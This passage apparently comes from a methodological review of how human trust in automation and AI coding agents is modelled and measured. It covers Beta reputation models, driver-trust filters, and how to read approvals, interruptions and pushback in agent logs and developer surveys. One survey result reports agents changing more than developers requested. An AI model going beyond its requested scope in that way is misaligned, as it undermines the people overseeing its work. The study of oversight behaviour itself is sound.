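These models represent trust with a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *α* and *β*. Each success adds to *α* and each failure adds to *β*. Estimated trust is *α*/(*α* + *β*). If *α* is 8 and *β* is 2, estimated trust is 0.80, and a failure that adds 2 to *β* lowers it to 0.67. If *α* is 80 and *β* is 20, the same failure lowers it only to 0.78.

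A model that estimates trust by counting successes and failures responds less and less to new events as the record grows, unless it discounts old evidence. Researchers can do this by multiplying the old counts by a discount factor at each step. If each success or failure adds 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimate eventually behaves like an exponentially weighted average that gives the newest observation a weight of 0.1, so its memory is about ten observations.

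Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, wanted to follow trust during a task as well as after it. In their experiment, a robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. The researchers used a person's demonstrations to build a score between −1 and 1 for each step. A score above a fitted threshold increased *α*, and any other score increased *β*.

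They compared this model with their own version of Guo and Yang's, which updated only once per task. Over five test runs, the step-by-step estimates differed from the participant's final ratings by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the once-per-task model. That simpler model was more accurate in the first two runs, where the robot succeeded.

This evidence is very weak because the study had one participant, who gave only two different ratings in the five runs. He also rated his trust only after each task, so the experiment could not show whether the estimates were right at any earlier step. The fine detail in the curve came from the robot's scores.

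Once researchers have fitted the model, it also takes no input from the person's behaviour. If two supervisors watched the same refunds and the shop used the same parameters for both, their estimated trust would be identical, even if one had switched the agent off. A Beta model is useful for predicting how a record of successes and failures affects trust, but inferring a particular person's trust from her behaviour would require adding her checks or takeovers to the model's inputs.

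### Models of drivers

In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues used a Kalman filter to track drivers' trust in a simulated car that can drive itself but may ask them to take over. According to Jeevanandam and Jain's summary, the filter combines eye tracking, time spent using the automation and performance on another task with correct alarms, false alarms and missed hazards.

A Kalman filter weights each measurement by its precision. If the uncertainty about trust before a measurement equals the noise variance of a self-report, the report gets a weight of 0.5. A gaze reading with four times the noise variance would get 0.2. The gaze readings can still dominate the estimate if there are hundreds of them between reports, so it matters whether they are independent.

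Jeevanandam and Jain's method keeps a set of values that trust could have and removes those that don't fit the driver's behaviour, without assigning probabilities to the noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust is between 0.50 and 0.70 and can change by at most 0.05 in a second. A second later, it must be between 0.45 and 0.75. If the driver is then using the automation, which she does only when her trust is at least 0.60, the range narrows to 0.60–0.75. If she also reports a trust of 0.70, with an error of at most 0.05, it narrows to 0.65–0.75.

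Sometimes no value fits all the evidence, which shows that the model contains a mistake. The researchers then refit the model at the driver's next report.

They tested the method with 20 people in a driving simulator. They fitted a separate model for each person to the first part of that person's record and tested it on the rest. The inputs were roadworks, second-by-second use of the automation, and occasional reports of trust, perceived risk and workload. One driver, for example, was more likely to use the automation when her trust was above 0.65 and her perceived risk was below 0.30.

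The main measure of accuracy was how often the estimated set overlapped with the driver's later reports. They overlapped at least 75% of the time for 11 of the 14 drivers with listed results. However, a wide set overlaps with a report more easily than a narrow one. Of the four drivers with 100% agreement, two had sets that covered more than a third of all possible values. Another had sets that covered only 0.4%, which makes the agreement much more impressive.

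The researchers also predicted whether drivers would be using the automation in 60 seconds' time. They scored the predictions by how often a moment of use received a higher predicted probability than a moment of manual driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The set-based method averaged 0.82. A probabilistic method with the same personal models scored 0.76, and predictions that ignored everything after the first part of the drive scored 0.68. Scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.27.

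The automation never made a mistake in this study, so the results don't show how well the method would follow trust after an error. The researchers also had to leave out three drivers who never switched between automatic and manual control during the first part, because their records gave no information about when they would switch. The method would have the same problem in a shop where supervisors always leave the agent running.

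### Long gaps between periods of use

Trust can also change between observations, while the person isn't using the system. In driving-simulator research on takeover warnings, drivers' trust rose during a short period of use. Four months later it had fallen, but it was still higher than before the experiment. Drivers' initial trust and general readiness to trust affected their ratings throughout.

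The drifting-level model would not have predicted this fall. Without new observations, its estimate stays the same but becomes less certain. If the level drifts randomly by 2 points a day, four months add about 22 points of uncertainty, but a rise remains as likely as a fall.

A researcher can instead assume that trust gradually returns towards a personal baseline. If the difference from the baseline shrinks by a factor *φ* each day, then after *k* days:

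trust = baseline + *φ*ᵏ × (trust at the end of use − baseline)

Suppose a driver's trust is 50 before the experiment, 70 afterwards and 60 four months later. If her baseline is still 50, *φ* is about 0.994 and her trust will continue to fall. But her experience may have raised her baseline to 60, and her trust may have reached it within two weeks. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single later measurement, so they need at least one more, either during the gap or after it.

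The shop therefore needs a new baseline when a supervisor returns from long leave. If it carries on from its last estimate of her trust, it may blame the agent's first refunds after her return for a loss of trust that happened while she was away.

### Update rules, individual differences and self-reports

Researchers often choose the rules for how trust changes for convenience. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray's model adds up earlier trust, performance and faults without explaining why trust should be a sum or testing whether it is. For example, a fault may reduce trust more when performance is already poor, and a simple sum would miss this.

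Chen and colleagues' model was built on the assumption that a success with a given object had the same effect on trust whenever it happened, but they found that successes in the first two movements raised trust more than later ones. When they allowed for this, the best plan had the robot reach for the can second instead of fourth.

Parameters also differ between people. Chen and colleagues fitted one model to everyone but acknowledge that people may need different ones. In the drifting-level example, the same weight can be close to ideal for one supervisor and make the estimate worse for another. Personal models avoid this but need enough varied behaviour from each person. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest starting from values estimated across a group, which would help when a person's own record is short.

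Most of these models also reduce trust in a system to a single number. In an online survey about a simulated drone, whether people handed over control depended on their judgements of the drone's capability and intentions as well as their overall trust. A model with one hidden number has to treat any such influence as trust or as noise.

Validation against self-reports is a further weakness. If researchers both fit and test a model with ratings, good agreement may show only that the model has learned how people fill in the questionnaire. Mangalindan and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, because they used only behaviour for their estimates. Without a check like this, there is little reason to call their hidden state trust, because tiredness could also make a person's interventions cluster.

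Researchers can test a model on later behaviour instead, but people often carry on with what they are doing. A rule that predicts a driver will be in the same mode a minute later could be right in most cases without using any information about trust. Jeevanandam and Jain did not compare their predictions with such a rule. The shop could make this comparison by fitting its model to the first month of refunds and predicting the second. If the model predicts takeovers and checks no better than the no-change rule or an exponentially weighted average, the comparison does not justify its extra assumptions.

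## Interpreting measures that point in different directions

Suppose the refund agent's supervisor used to approve every payment in advance. She now lets payments go through automatically but interrupts the agent more often. The automatic approvals suggest that she trusts it more, but the interruptions suggest less trust. If each measure rises by one standard deviation, a score that adds automatic approvals and subtracts interruptions will show no change.

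Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the same pattern on a large scale. The AI company studied users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

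Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects accumulating trust, and that the rise in interruptions reflects active monitoring. Both readings are plausible, but other explanations would fit the same trends.

Some interruptions also have little to do with trust. Anthropic used its own model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step herself or had changed the requirements.

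### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

We can check how much of the increase this could explain. Suppose a user's chance of interrupting a turn depends only on whether automatic approval is on, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. If *m* is the interruption rate with manual approval and *a* the rate with automatic approval, then:

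0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%, so people would have to interrupt 21 times as often in automatic sessions as in manual ones. If they interrupted only three times as often, the shift to automatic approval would raise the overall rate from 5% to about 6.4%, and something else would have to explain the remaining 2.6 points. Separate interruption rates for manual and automatic sessions, at each level of experience, would show how much the shift contributes.

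Even a large difference in interruption rates between sessions with and without automatic approval wouldn't show that people's attitudes had changed. Someone who switches on automatic approval can no longer reject an action before it happens, so she has to interrupt to express the same doubts. For example, a new user might reject 4 of the agent's 100 proposed actions and interrupt 1 other. Later, with automatic approval on, she might interrupt 5 actions out of 100. She interrupts five times as often as before, but her total rate of stopping the agent is still 5 in 100.

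Researchers can test this by dividing the total number of rejections and interruptions by the number of actions the agent proposed or took. They could also give a random group of new users automatic approval from the start. If these users interrupted as often as experienced users do in automatic sessions, the setting would explain the interruptions better than experience does.

Developers also control agents in ways that neither count includes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large company. They found four forms of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result afterwards. Interruptions are mainly part of monitoring.

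Many developers combine several forms of oversight. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about oversight, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% constrain the agent in advance. A developer who starts spending more time setting limits may interrupt the agent less without trusting it more.

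### Harder tasks and longer turns

Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Anthropic mentions this possibility and found that people interrupted more often on complex tasks. To test it, researchers could compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty, then combine the results using the same mix of tasks for both groups. If the gap in interruptions disappeared, harder work would explain it.

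Turns also vary widely in length. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes by January 2026. A 45-second turn and a 45-minute turn each count as one turn, although a user has far more time to interrupt the longer one.

Suppose new users' turns last one minute and new users interrupt 5% of them. If experienced users are equally likely to interrupt in any given second, but their turns last 1 minute 50 seconds, they will interrupt about 9% of turns simply because the turns are longer. An analyst could rule out this explanation by counting interruptions per minute of work, or per action, instead of per turn.

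### Better detection of errors

An experienced user may also interrupt more because she notices more mistakes. Anthropic suggests that such users have "more honed instincts" about when to step in. Her trust has not necessarily fallen, and it may even have risen if she is confident that she can catch mistakes.

Researchers can distinguish better error detection from a greater readiness to stop the agent only if they know which turns contained an error. In this invented example, each user completes 1,000 turns, and 100 of them contain an error that calls for an interruption.

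| User | Interruptions in 100 turns with an error | Interruptions in 900 turns without one | Total | Ability to tell them apart (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 40 | 10 | 50 (5%) | 2.0 |
| Experienced user who detects more errors | 80 | 10 | 90 (9%) | 3.1 |
| Experienced user who is readier to interrupt | 59 | 31 | 90 (9%) | 2.0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to recognise a signal from her readiness to respond. Its measure of ability is:

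*d*′ = *z*(share of errors interrupted) − *z*(share of error-free turns interrupted)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but only one is better than the new user at telling errors from sound work. The other interrupts both errors and sound work more often than the new user does, which could mean that she has come to expect more mistakes.

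Researchers could get the data by having independent programmers judge a random sample of turns, including turns that nobody interrupted. Judging only the interrupted turns would show how many interruptions were justified, but not how many errors the users missed.

### Selection of the users who stay

Anthropic's curves may partly reflect differences between the people at each level of experience, rather than changes that come with experience. The analysis covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to average about five a day. Few people use a coding agent that heavily, and those who do may have been unusual from the start.

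Selection alone can make both automatic approval and interruption more common among experienced users, even if no user's behaviour changes. Suppose 90% of newcomers are casual users, who approve everything automatically in 17% of sessions and interrupt 4.5% of turns. The other 10% are heavy users, who approve everything automatically in 45% of sessions and interrupt 9% of turns. The averages among newcomers are then about 20% and 5%. If only the heavy users reach 750 sessions, the averages at that point are 45% and 9%.

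Large differences between developers make this more plausible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Lasting differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in their ratings, and average differences between activities explained 2.1%. Most of the remaining 70.3% could be error or each developer's own pattern across activities, so we shouldn't treat autonomy as a fixed trait. Developers' ratings of two activities would correlate only weakly, at about 0.28 after removing the average differences between activities.

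Researchers could test this directly by taking every user who reached 750 sessions and comparing that user's first 50 sessions with the latest 50. If these users already approved 45% of their sessions automatically at the start, selection explains the rise. If they started at 20%, something changed as they used the agent.

That change might still come from something other than experience. A user's 750th session happens months after her 10th, perhaps with a better model and a redesigned product. Researchers can separate the effect of experience from the effect of such changes by comparing people who reached the same number of sessions on different dates.

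With a detailed log, they can test several explanations together. Each row would cover one opportunity, such as a minute of the agent's work, and the model would be:

log-odds of an interruption = user's usual level + *b*₁ × experience + *b*₂ × automatic approval + *b*₃ × task difficulty + *b*₄ × error

If the model estimates a separate usual level for every user, *b*₁ reflects change within people. If *b*₁ falls to nearly zero once automatic approval is added, the change of setting explains most of the trend. To test whether users get better at detecting errors, researchers can add the product of experience and error, which shows whether people become more responsive to real mistakes in particular.

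They should also report the results from a model that does not control for automatic approval. A user may switch it on because she has come to trust the agent, and controlling for it would then remove part of the change they want to measure.

### Interruptions and other pushback in SWE-chat

Most resistance to an agent comes after it has finished a turn. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who agreed to log their work with coding agents on public software projects. They first released the data in April 2026, and by September it included almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

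In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. But they pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Interruptions and pushback together affected 50.2% of prompts, so a researcher who counted only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of these reactions.

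Even a small change in when people object could produce a large relative change in how often they interrupt. Suppose a user interrupts 5% of the agent's turns and pushes back after another 45%. If she later interrupts 9% and pushes back after 41%, her interruptions have nearly doubled, but she still objects to half of the agent's turns and may just have learned to object sooner.

Interruptions and pushback both remained fairly stable from January to September 2026. During the same project, however, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. By that measure, developers were relying on agents far more.

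This stability doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because Baumann and colleagues plotted interruption rates by date, while Anthropic plotted them by user experience. Suppose every user's interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% with experience. If half of each month's users are new and half are experienced, the monthly average stays at 7%. The number of projects in SWE-chat more than tripled between the April and September releases, so new users could have hidden such a rise. The data come from 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session, so researchers could follow at least some of them over time.

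Pushback in these data is hard to interpret as distrust for two reasons. The language model that labelled the prompts was told to count a change of requirements as pushback even when the agent had done nothing wrong. The model also matched the human labels on whether there was any pushback in 79 of 100 test prompts, while two human annotators had agreed with each other in 85 of 90.

The logs are saved only with committed code, so sessions in which developers abandoned all of the agent's work are also missing. Developers may have trusted the agent least in these sessions.

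### Why developers intervene or approve

Wu and colleagues asked developers in August and September 2026 why they intervened. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Fewer said they intervened because the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

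These answers fit the idea that people intervene in response to particular mistakes. A developer can stop an agent that has misread her instructions and still think it is a good programmer. But each percentage is the share of developers who selected a reason, so it doesn't show how often that reason led to an intervention. The percentages also can't show how many mistakes developers missed.

Developers in the survey were also often careful in one kind of checking but not in another. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two researchers, one measuring trust by code review and the other by approvals, could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same developer.

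Developers who knew about the risks didn't approve actions more carefully either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Awareness of a danger is therefore a poor measure of how much risk a developer sees in a particular request.

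Approvals may increase because people are tired of giving them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said the requests were all similar and added, "I stopped caring". Another, in a hurry to deliver something, often approved requests without much thought. Such users might switch on automatic approval to escape the requests, even if their opinion of the agent had not improved.

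A user's decision about a proposed plan is likely to be better evidence about trust than another routine approval, provided that rejections are related to trust and not just to the quality of the plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve nearly all routine permission prompts but reject proposed plans far more often. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan was the agent's last step in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only about 0.1% of the agents' tool calls.

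### Checking a measure before calling it trust

Before treating any of these behaviours as a measure of trust, a researcher can make six checks.

1. Count the opportunities. Record when the person could have approved, rejected or interrupted something, and see whether the conclusion survives a change of unit. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December. That is a fall of 39%, but if sessions had meanwhile become half as long in turns, interventions per turn would have risen by 22%.

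2. Find out what happens by default. A new Claude Code user who had never opened the settings appeared to supervise every action closely. Researchers should separate people who chose a setting from people who merely kept it, and look for changes in behaviour when the default changes.

3. Measure workload. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. A researcher can record deadlines, the number of agents running at once and the amount of code waiting for review. If a developer's approvals rise before every deadline and fall afterwards, they mainly reflect pressure.

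4. Measure self-confidence. Before each task, ask the person how well she expects to do it without the agent. Wu and colleagues found that 59% of developers worked without an agent when they could do the task faster or more easily themselves, and 51% did so to understand a problem or practise a skill. Neither reason requires distrust. It is best to report results both with and without an adjustment for confidence.

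5. Compare the behaviour with another measure of trust, such as a short rating after each session. If the true correlation is *r*, and the two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, the researcher should expect to observe *r*√(*R*₁*R*₂). With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, that is only 0.38. A weak correlation may therefore come from too few observations, while a correlation in the wrong direction over a long record suggests that the behaviour measures something else.

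Ratings can be wrong too. In one survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents thought they fully understood what their agents did, although 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which reviewers treated code labelled as AI-written differently from how they said they would. When a rating and a behaviour disagree, neither is automatically correct. If they still disagree after these checks, reporting them separately is better than averaging them, just as researchers keep a person's scores separate when her behaviour differs between situations.

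6. Predict a behaviour that did not go into the score. A researcher might calculate a trust score from a developer's approvals and interruptions in the first month, then predict whether she lets the agent work on a live system in the second. The score should improve on a prediction from her settings, workload and self-confidence alone, and the test should use people whose data played no part in building it. An improvement from 70% to 71% among 200 developers amounts to two more correct predictions, which could easily be luck. Even a clear improvement might come from a general willingness to take risks. To test for this, the researcher can check whether the score predicts equally well how the developer treats tools that have nothing to do with the agent. If it does, it probably measures her attitude to risk more than her trust in the agent.
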